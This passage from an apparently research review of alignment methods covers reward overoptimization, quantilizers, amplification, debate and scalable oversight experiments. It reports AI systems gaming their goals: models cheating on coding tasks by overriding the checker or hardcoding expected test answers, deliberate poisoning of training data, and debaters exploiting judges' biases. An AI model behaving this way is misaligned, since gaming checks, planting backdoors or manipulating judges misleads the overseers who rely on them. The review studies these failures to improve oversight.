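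Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, to see whether scores are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in practice. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although the medium-sized model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that heavy tails were not a problem for those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Earlier experiments had still found that true performance falls when a model is optimized too strongly for a learned reward, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between *X* and *V*.

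Later work mostly supports this account. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) artificially made rewards heavy-tailed. With a KL penalty, the score on a separate reward, used as a stand-in for the true one, first rose with the training reward and then fell. The relationship between the two rewards was steadier with a penalty based on Rényi divergence. Rényi divergence of order 1 is KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to the actions whose probability has risen most. At infinite order, only the largest increase counts, and a quantilizer limits that same increase.

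Errors can do harm even without heavy tails. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious part, and constructs a case with two points in which training lowers the true acceptance rate. For example, suppose the base model gives two answers equally often. People would accept the first 80% of the time and the second 60% of the time, but the second is longer and raters favor longer answers. If the reward model scores them 0.4 and 0.8 and β is 0.1, training makes the system give the second answer 98% of the time, and acceptance drops from 70% to about 60%.

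Another approach is to improve the ratings instead of the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar outputs. Training on an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty gave poor results, but the pessimistic model needed no penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that a system with a divergence penalty can get near the best true performance only if either the reference policy or the learned reward is good enough. For performance, then, being able to trust one can make up for not being able to trust the other.

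### A model of people that cannot rule things out

The heavy-tail problem would remain even if the base model were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the base model only predicts what that person would do.

Training a model to imitate people keeps *D*_KL(person ‖ model) small, so the model gives reasonable probability to whatever people do. But it may still give some probability to things they would never do. If the operator would never open a certain valve during a flood but the model puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, an assistant that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the operator.

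A careful model will make many such errors in new situations, because it has not seen enough to rule things out. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves, and pick some simple event that has never happened.
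2. Write a second hypothesis that is identical until the event happens, and from then on pursues high reward by any means.
3. The two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, so no data can favour one over the other.
4. The second program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to take it fairly seriously.

If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A system that waits for the event can then pursue reward for any length of time, with a one-time penalty of about 14 nats. This bound does not depend on how safe the person is or how much data the imitator has. More data does make the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

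They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The system played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was an automatic classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The system learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher got a silent student, whose empty replies counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Shorter turns also meant that more of them fitted into the conversation. Starting the silence used most of the KL budget, and continuing it used little more.

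A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the system probably differed more from real people than from the base model's imitation of them. Another language model, comparing transcripts, chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had lower divergence per token, but the silence was no less frequent. A limit that looks strict for each token may therefore allow a large change overall.

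The experiment shows that training can find simple, non-human behaviour that an imitative model has failed to rule out. But it is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a lot of reward, so the experiment does not confirm that reward-seeking policies are simple. Mixtral is also far from an ideal imitator.

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help where its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, this imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. The design relies on the demonstrator's answers where it is uncertain what they would do,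 so someone must be available to answer. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using a simple collection of models instead where a catastrophe is possible.

A bad output gets through only if it is possible under the base model and scored highly by the reward model, but training searches for outputs that meet both conditions. The base model and the ratings are therefore not independent checks, and multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance of a bad output.

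### Leaving the user no worse off

Kosoy's later work on delegation begins with what she calls the Hippocratic principle: an AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. Formally, for every event *T* at which one might measure the outcome,

E_υ[(E_user[*V*_υ(*T*)] − E_AI[*V*_υ(*T*)])₊] ≤ a small bound

Here υ is a way the world might be, drawn from the system's prior, and *V* is how good the user would consider the outcome. The two inner averages are what the user achieves alone and what the AI achieves. The plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, so the system cannot offset harm in one possible world with good in another.

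A system that always delegates satisfies the principle trivially. To do better, Kosoy proposed Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, in which the user keeps reporting how likely she is to have succeeded or failed by each future time if she continues alone. The system uses her actions as a base distribution and her reports as a score, and it delegates to her whenever it can't improve on what she would do alone.

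Suppose a flood has damaged the water works and repairs will take days. One manoeuvre might go like this:

1. The assistant delegates at first, and learns what the operator tends to do and how her reports change afterwards.
2. She reports a 30% chance of eventually restoring the supply, and a 1% chance of failing within the next hour.
3. The assistant draws five plans for the hour from its model of what she would do. It carries out the one that it expects to lead to the most hopeful report.
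4. After the hour she reports again, and the assistant either delegates or begins another manoeuvre.

A plan might corrupt the report instead of improving the situation. Kosoy counts corruption as failure, so if the operator's estimate is accurate, the probability ε that her own behaviour leads to corruption within the hour is at most 1%. If the assistant selects from the top fraction φ of her plans, the quantilizer bound limits its probability of causing corruption to ε/φ. Taking the best of five plans corresponds roughly to φ = 0.2, which gives a limit of 5%.

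A reader illustrated this with a user who might, at most 1% of the time, eat a cannabis brownie that would make her more optimistic about the task and worse at it. Because she would report very favourably afterwards, the assistant picks the brownie whenever it is among the five plans, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the assistant probably does something better than she would have done. If she would succeed 30% of the time alone, choosing among five plans is worthwhile if the chance of success in those other cases is above 31.6%.

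The manoeuvres have to be short because people want help with tasks they would probably fail at. The operator expects to fail at the whole repair 70% of the time. With an ε of 70%, the bound would be 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, which is more than 1 and so would guarantee nothing. But she does not expect to fail soon, so a more hopeful report after an hour is likely to be genuine.

The risk still accumulates with repetition. After 24 manoeuvres at the 5% limit, the chance of corruption would be 71%, compared with 21% if the operator spent those hours working alone at her 1% limit. To reduce it, the assistant would have to select less strongly or act only when the reported risk was much lower. Kosoy intends the system to choose settings that provably improve the user's prospects, and to delegate otherwise. She presented the manoeuvres as evidence that the principle is achievable, and expected that a system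 might find better strategies. She later wrote that her first description of the method was not entirely right and pointed to a better version.

In this design, one kind of trust can make up for another. In Kosoy's earlier work, an advisor who played Russian roulette once and survived could lead the system to treat it as safe and play repeatedly. Here the system accounts for how rarely she would play, so the filter limits how often the assistant can. But the protection her actions provide depends on her judging and reporting risk accurately. If she reports a 1% risk of failing within the hour and the true figure is 10%, the bound on corruption rises from 5% to 50%.

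### The objection from chess

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal pointed out that chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people consider bad. A system that has to please its user at every stage would miss such moves. His more serious worry was that people may also like a move for the wrong reasons. Computers are so much better at chess that people might misjudge a large share of the moves that both rate highly, and a quantilizer avoids mistakes only when they are rare.

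Kosoy accepted that the system would play worse than an unrestricted one. Each manoeuvre would lead to a position that the user considers good but would have needed luck to reach. Over a whole game, this should produce play well above the user's own level, which might be good enough. She also preferred to assume that users are good at both evaluating and searching but lack information that the AI has, and rejected the idea that they are good at evaluating and bad at searching. Someone who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game can trust it without understanding it.

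This is a reasonable answer to the loss of performance, but it helps less with misjudged positions. If a player overrates 10% of the positions she would normally reach, and those look best to her, then the one she rates highest out of five will be overrated 41% of the time. In chess, an exhaustive search would show which positions she had overrated, but most real tasks have no such search.

The commenter also imagined an AI that badly wants to turn off the stars and works towards this through steps that each look harmless. Kosoy replied that the system has no long-term goal of its own, because each manoeuvre aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that manoeuvre. The commenter withdrew the objection but remarked that this relies heavily on the user's estimates.

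### Iterated amplification

Christiano's iterated amplification tries to extend what an overseer can do by letting her consult AI systems trained on her own work. It alternates between two steps:

1. *Distillation.* Train a model to answer questions as the overseer does. It will be slightly less competent than her, but much faster.
2. *Amplification.* Let the overseer use many copies of the model. She breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives them to the copies, and combines their answers.

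The next model learns from the overseer and her copies together, and the process repeats. If every copy were perfect, the result would behave like a tree of people consulting people who consult more people. Researchers call this ideal HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

At the water works, the question might be whether to take a filter out of service next week. The operator could ask how much water the town will need, how much the other filters can handle and what the weather will be like. One copy might then split the demand question by district.

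The overseer has to divide questions well, answer the simplest ones correctly and combine the answers, so the design relies on several assumptions at once. Suppose each question leads to three more, down to five levels below the original question. The tree then contains 364 questions. If the people or models handling them make a mistake on one in 1,000, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is wrong about 31% of the time. Asking each question several times removes random errors, but systematic errors recur throughout the tree because everyone in it is a copy of the same person.

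Text that persuades or manipulates one copy of the overseer could also corrupt the others if that copy passes it on. One proposed defence is to show each copy only a very small amount of text, but researchers disagree about whether people restricted this way could solve hard problems.

### Does the overseer need to be an expert?

The distillation step can use imitation or ratings. With imitation, the model learns to reproduce the answers the overseer reaches with help from her copies. With ratings, the model produces two answers, the overseer uses the copies to decide which is better, and the model learns to give answers she will prefer.

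Wei Dai asked Christiano whether this changes how much the overseer has to know. Suppose the task is to design a secure code, and one subtask is to break a candidate design. Dai thought that with imitation, the overseer would have to know how to divide codebreaking into steps. That seemed to require an expert, and even an expert would be limited to known methods. With ratings or debate, the overseer would only have to recognise a successful attack.

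Christiano disagreed, because an overseer who knows nothing about codebreaking can always divide the task like this:

- Ask one copy to solve the task.
- Ask another copy to solve the task.
- Generate a random solution.
- Evaluate all three and keep the best.

This reproduces trial and error within imitation, using roughly the same amount of computation. But Christiano said it is dangerous in the same way as training on ratings, and he would prefer to divide the task in a way that avoids this danger. After 16 levels, the procedure has compared 131,071 random solutions, so a rare mistake in the overseer's ratings is as likely to decide the outcome as in approval training with a search over that many solutions.

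Imitation does not need an expert, but an overseer without expertise may still have to rely on her judgment. The researcher William Saunders concluded that, in general, imitation-based amplification belongs in the same class as rating-based amplification unless developers restrict what the people in the tree may do. He suspected that restricting them while keeping the system capable would take a lot of further work.

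### Imitation or ratings?

Hubinger has argued for imitation because its ideal result is known. A perfect imitator would behave like HCH, a tree of carefully instructed humans, which people can reason about. With ratings, every level of the tree contains a model that optimizes for the overseer's approval, and Hubinger thinks it very likely that such models would learn to game it. The overseer could write her own answer first and then rate how closely the model's answer matches it, but this would not necessarily help, because seeing the model's answer could change her mind.

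One critic replied that human society is also just a group of people, yet it often does things that no sensible individual would choose. Dai pointed out that HCH would be perfectly safe if its members agreed to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it safe means little without saying how capable it has to be. Hubinger agreed and restated his view as a prediction that HCH with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe.

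Christiano includes ratings mainly because exact imitation is often harder than the task itself. A robot that approximately copies the movements of a person picking up a glass may fail to pick it up. In amplification, the model always has less capacity than the group it is copying, so its copy will always be approximate and may lose the properties that made the original safe. Ratings direct the model's limited capacity towards what matters to the overseer. Christiano also thought that researchers would have to find a way to supervise a model's work well enough in any case, which removes much of the benefit of avoiding ratings.

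Saunders leaned towards using imitation where possible and ratings where necessary. This would reduce how often the system exploits the overseer's judgment, but the hardest questions would probably need ratings, and the overseer is also most likely to misjudge those.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected to the scheme as a whole. He wrote that Christiano could answer many individual criticisms, but each answer seemed to make some other difficulty worse, and Yudkowsky could not see one consistent version in which everything worked. The choice between imitation and ratings illustrates his point. Perfect imitation would make the system easier to reason about but may be unachievable, while ratings make training practical but bring back the search for the overseer's mistakes. A defence of amplification therefore has to specify one version and show that its overseer can meet all of that version's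 requirements at once.

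## Experiments with imperfect demonstrations

The proofs about quantilizers establish a limit on the harm that filtering people's behaviour can do, but they do not show whether filtering works better than copying. Carey tested this in 2019 on three computer games in which the stated goal left out part of what mattered. Carey's systems learned from recordings of people, whereas the earlier grid test by Everitt and colleagues, in which the quantilizer's true reward varied a lot, involved no human players.

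### Carey's three games

In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and loses a point at every step until it reaches the finish on the right. In Hopper, the player moves the three joints of a simulated robot, which should stay upright and travel forward. In Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely by nudging the table. Carey treated this as behavior the designer did not want.

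| Game | Stated goal | True score | Human runs | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one per step | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time survived plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

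Carey played all the Mountain Car runs himself, and he and a student volunteer produced the Hopper runs in about four hours. The pinball runs came from a public dataset. For each game, he ranked the runs by how well they met the stated goal, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network to imitate those runs. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning system that maximised the stated goal.

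The maximising system gamed its goal in all three games. Its car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, its robot leaned forward and fell over, and its pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got higher true scores in all three. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with *q* = 0.01. That setting is outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 that Carey gives in his description of the method. His results also include *q* = 0.1, which is outside it too.

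Video Pinball was the only game that met the condition for the guarantee, because its hidden effect could only be a penalty, so in theory it should have suited the quantilizer best. But the guarantee only sets a minimum true score, which a quantilizer can meet without improving on imitation. The trained networks were also only approximate quantilizers, and at *q* = 0.01 they would have only about four of the 380 pinball games to learn from. Carey found no clear trend in the pinball quantilizers' points as *q* fell, so the networks had probably failed to reproduce the better play that the filter selected.

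In Hopper, human runs that leaned further forward also tended to do better, so ranking by lean picked out good runs, about 38 of them at *q* = 0.01. In Mountain Car, ranking by the stated reward may have picked out worse runs, since a car that lingers on the right-hand hill can collect more of that reward than one that finishes quickly. How well the goal matched the true score among human runs therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the theorem applied.

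The Hopper system also broke the theorem's condition that a system take only actions the demonstrators might take. Players could push each joint one way, push it the other way or leave it alone, but the trained system applied the average of its predictions, so it could use a force that was not available to any player.

These games show that a quantilizer can cope with mediocre demonstrators if the goal ranks their better runs higher. *When to use quantilization*, a post that uses the same framework as Carey's paper, makes the related assumption that teachers may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If they do, the filter may select for those mistakes.

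The games are much less informative about rare disasters. If players made a disastrous error once in 100,000 runs, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 5,116 recordings contained one. A fall in Hopper also does no harm beyond ending that run.

### Filtering what a language model writes

There appears to be no published test of quantilization, under that name, on a language model. Carey suggested in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that models such as GPT-3 can be seen as quantilizers, because they generate human-like text and the prompt selects part of what people might write. But he thought the resulting guarantees were very weak, because *q* is then the probability that a person would write that prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, the quantilizer bound allows an output to become up to a billion times as likely as it is in human writing. At the water works, this bound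 would not limit an error that the operator makes once in 100,000 times.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to a generative model that already imitates people. To the extent that filtering for the top answers makes the model more powerful, it also makes the model more dangerous. Filtering also takes a lot of computation, since keeping only the top 1% of answers, for example, means generating about 100 for each one used.

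The closest experiments concern best-of-*N* selection, in which a model generates *N* answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how the true quality of answers changes with their rank. One of their statistics, tail excess, is the average true quality of the top-ranked fraction minus the average for all answers. A quantilizer that kept that fraction would gain the same amount over plain sampling.

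In one test, a language model generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward model was given both the problem and the answer, the top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When one reward model was given only the answers, its top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, so a 0.01-quantilizer would have done worse than picking an answer at random. In public data on 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all were in code generation.

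Less extreme selection has also helped robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) generated 75 candidates for each choice and scored them with a fallible checker. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates raised the rate of safe completion by about 8 to 9 points from the unsteered robot's 43.8%. Spreading it too widely lost most of this gain, and no single setting was best for every kind of checker error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that hedging against misleading scores helps, because selecting harder for high scores raises true reward at first and then lowers it.

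These results support mild selection, but most concern fallible scoring of a model's output rather than errors in human demonstrations. They also measure average success. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to a fraction of the ranking much smaller than 1/*N* has little effect on best-of-*N* selection. With 256 answers, a flaw in the top 0.001% of the ranking could change the success rate by at most about 0.26 percentage points, even if every answer there were disastrous.

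### Models that outplay the people they copy

A filter needs a goal to rank actions by. Even without a goal, imitation can sometimes improve on the people being imitated, provided that they make different mistakes from one another. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models learned to predict the text of the next move without being told the rules.

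The results depended heavily on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choice. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move about as often as people did in similar positions, while near 0 it almost always plays its most probable move. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly between six different blunders. A model that imitates these players at temperature 1 blunders 60% of the time. At a temperature near 0 it always plays the right move, because that is the most common one. But if the 60% all make the same blunder, the model makes it every time at low temperature. Lowering the temperature can therefore remove scattered errors, but it makes shared ones more frequent.

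The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. On average, lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position, and raised how often it played the best move from 23% to 30%. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Moves in common positions varied less in the data from stronger players, which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

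*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with invented facts. Each simulated expert believed some true facts and some false ones, and a small language model learned from what they wrote. When each expert was right about 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were so scattered that the right one was usually the most common.

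Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions. A model trained on people's writing may still do well if they mostly write about what they know. In a second set of experiments, each simulated expert had a speciality, and the model could become highly accurate when there were enough experts and they rarely wrote outside their specialities. This supports letting an overseer decline to answer, because an expert who stays silent at least adds no false answers to the training data.

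These experiments suggest that whether a copy of the water works operator repeats her rare disasters depends heavily on what causes them. Suppose her overall error rate is 1 in 100,000. If she once mistypes a dose in a routine situation that she otherwise handles well, a copy at low temperature would almost never repeat the slip. But if she gives a sound command in 99,999 ordinary situations and does the wrong thing every time in one unusual situation, the disaster is her most common action there, and lowering the temperature makes the copy more certain to choose it.

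Chess ratings cannot measure how well a model handles either kind of disaster. Each rating came from 300 games, or roughly 11,500 moves assuming typical game lengths. An error that occurs once in 100,000 moves would have an 11% chance of appearing in those games, and would lose the model only one game if it did.

### Flaws that spread beyond the examples

Consistent flaws in training data can affect a model's behavior well outside the task where they occur. Betley et al. (2025) described *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples leads a language model to misbehave on a broad range of unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven.

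Their experiments give some indication of why the damage spreads. The narrow training changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated test questions. The original model's activity could also help predict which questions it would answer badly after training. In one case they tried different training schedules, but found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. An overseer who checks only the demonstrated task could therefore miss much of the damage.

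*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar spread in models that cheat on programming tasks. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, cheating became more common in every model tested, rising from 3% to 38% in one of them. In the original setting, the models cheated by overriding the program that checked their work. On a different programming test, some wrote code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests, and 5–40% of the solutions that passed those tests showed signs of this. Because reinforcement learning consistently increased the spread, these results are weaker evidence about what a system picks up from imitation alone.

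These findings suggest that learning from demonstrations is not robust to concentrated flaws, even in a narrow task. They do not show that one disastrous command among 100,000 sound ones would have the same effect. In narrow training, bad examples make up much of the data at that stage, whereas the operator's disasters would be scattered through a record of mostly sensible behaviour.

### How few harmful examples matter

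A small share of bad examples may still affect a model if they are consistent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) deliberately added harmful documents to the training data of language models. About 250 documents affected models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. No attack with 100 documents succeeded. In smaller experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

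For the largest model, the harmful documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. So a low error rate does not show that the errors are harmless, because their number can matter more than their share. If a company pooled 25 million commands from towns whose operators gave a disastrous command once in 100,000 times, the records would contain about 250 disastrous commands. Adding more data of the same quality would increase that number.

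But the researchers designed their documents to teach one consistent response to one particular signal. Mistyped doses, misread dials and wrongly opened valves share no such pattern, so 250 of them would probably have much less effect. The closer human parallel is a mistake that operators everywhere make in the same way, such as misreading a rare combination of alarms. The experiment does not measure how many mistakes of that kind it would take to teach a system to repeat them.

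## Experiments with fallible judges

A system that learns from ratings depends on people judging answers they could not have produced. To test whether they can, researchers usually give people questions outside their expertise, along with answers from an AI system that is often but not always right. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and concluded that some of this gain probably did not come from judging the model.

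### What the judges already knew

On the factual questions, participants whose final answer was right had taken an average of 4.5 conversation turns, and those whose final answer was wrong had taken 5.6. Participants who never consulted the model did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

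If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest, the rule gives the right answer 82.5% of the time, even though the person never catches the model in a mistake. The gain comes entirely from questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

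The evidence for the rule is indirect, since hard questions may lead to longer conversations. Bowman's participants also answered questions about long stories they had no time to read. Prior knowledge didn't help on that task, and the length of the conversation wasn't clearly related to accuracy. This fits the explanation, but it also means the rule cannot account for any gains on the task.

### Checking an answer can increase trust in it

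Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and were initially right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who only talked to the model reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Others first read the model's arguments for both options and reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but the overall benefit was not significant.

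Participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time, perhaps because the participant phrased the question differently or because the model's answers vary at random. In another 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways.

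In the main experiment, people had more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group did better than if it had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

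The research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though by less in those cases. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. On questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These errors look largely systematic. The log-odds that participants gave to the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. We would expect this if the same wrong answers misled most people who saw them.

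The experiment could reliably detect only improvements of about 8% or more, and it tested laypeople with one simple form of help. Recchia and colleagues say their results show little about stronger methods, such as debate over several turns. But the experiment sets a useful standard for those methods, which is that a judge who uses them should do better than one who always accepts the system's own answer.

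### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reach a correct verdict without understanding the problem. In the companion paper *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five sets of long solutions in which experts had marked the errors. These marks let them test separately whether a judge notices that a solution is wrong and whether the judge can say why.

On one set of programming problems, human experts judged whether arguments about programs were correct. They scored 0.89 out of 1, but described the actual flaw in a faulty argument only 60% of the time. When the argument reached the right conclusion about the program for the wrong reasons, they found the flaw 26% of the time. The best AI model did better on all three measures, but still found only 40% of the flaws in arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons.

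A clinician who reviewed medical solutions named the error in 34% of the flawed ones, while the best model named it in 80%. The human figure comes from only one person, and a language model decided whether each description matched the experts' own. Some of the low scores may also reflect disagreement between experts about how to describe an error. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer can reach the correct verdict without understanding the flaw, and training that rewards only verdicts would not reveal this.

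### When debate helps a weaker judge

Debate should help with this problem, because the second debater has a reason to point out the flaw. The best-known early success was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues. Two language models debated questions about a story that they could read and quote from, but that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate, and model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

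Much of this gain may have come from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently improve on letting the judge answer directly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates the successes from the failures. In their version, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a setup in which the judge hears only the first model defending its solution.

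Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. Most of the gain came from a drop of 7 to 10 points in how often the judge accepted wrong solutions. It rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

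Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions held or failed together, the experiment cannot show which matters more. The results do suggest that developers could test whether the critic knows more than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

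### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

People often come to a debate with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 64% to 71% in the mainstream group and from 62% to 69% among the sceptics. By comparison, *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56%.

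Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar comparison with 507 people. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Each person judged one case. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each.

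| What participants saw or did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in all three debate rows were statistically significant. But the people who judged debates alone started below the 50% that random guessing would give. About nine points of their 16-point gain could therefore have come from losing confidence in a false belief, without learning which answer was right. The consultancy group started at 51%, so it could not have improved in this way.

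Participants' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. In the pooled data, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. These confident verdicts made up only 28% of the total. A design could train only on them, as long as debaters did not learn to inspire false confidence. Recchia's participants, who had checked an answer without hearing an opponent, grew more confident whether the answer was right or wrong.

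Results with model judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Developers who replace human judges with cheaper models therefore cannot assume that a result with people will hold for the models.

### Rhetoric that works for either side

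Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can exploit predictable weaknesses in human judgment. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- repeating an early piece of information to anchor the judge's view,
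- arguing from logical fallacies,
- using technical jargon, or
- adding length.

The techniques moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. In an evenly matched debate, a shift of this size would let the side using the technique win about 59% of the time. Training would then reward the technique alongside honest argument, and because the error is systematic, a debater could learn to exploit it.

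The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was individually significant. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none of them the other way, so typical bad rhetoric might have less effect. But they only instructed the debaters to use these techniques, and a debater trained against human judges for a long time might find more effective ones.

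Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulative side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This offers some hope for training judges to recognise manipulation, although people who were already sceptical of an argument may have been more likely to call it biased.

Accuracy was also much higher when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, at 63% compared with 41%. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the speaking order was fixed within each story and the culprit's accuser spoke first in only two of the four. Those two mysteries may have been easier to solve.

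### Does it help to add judges?

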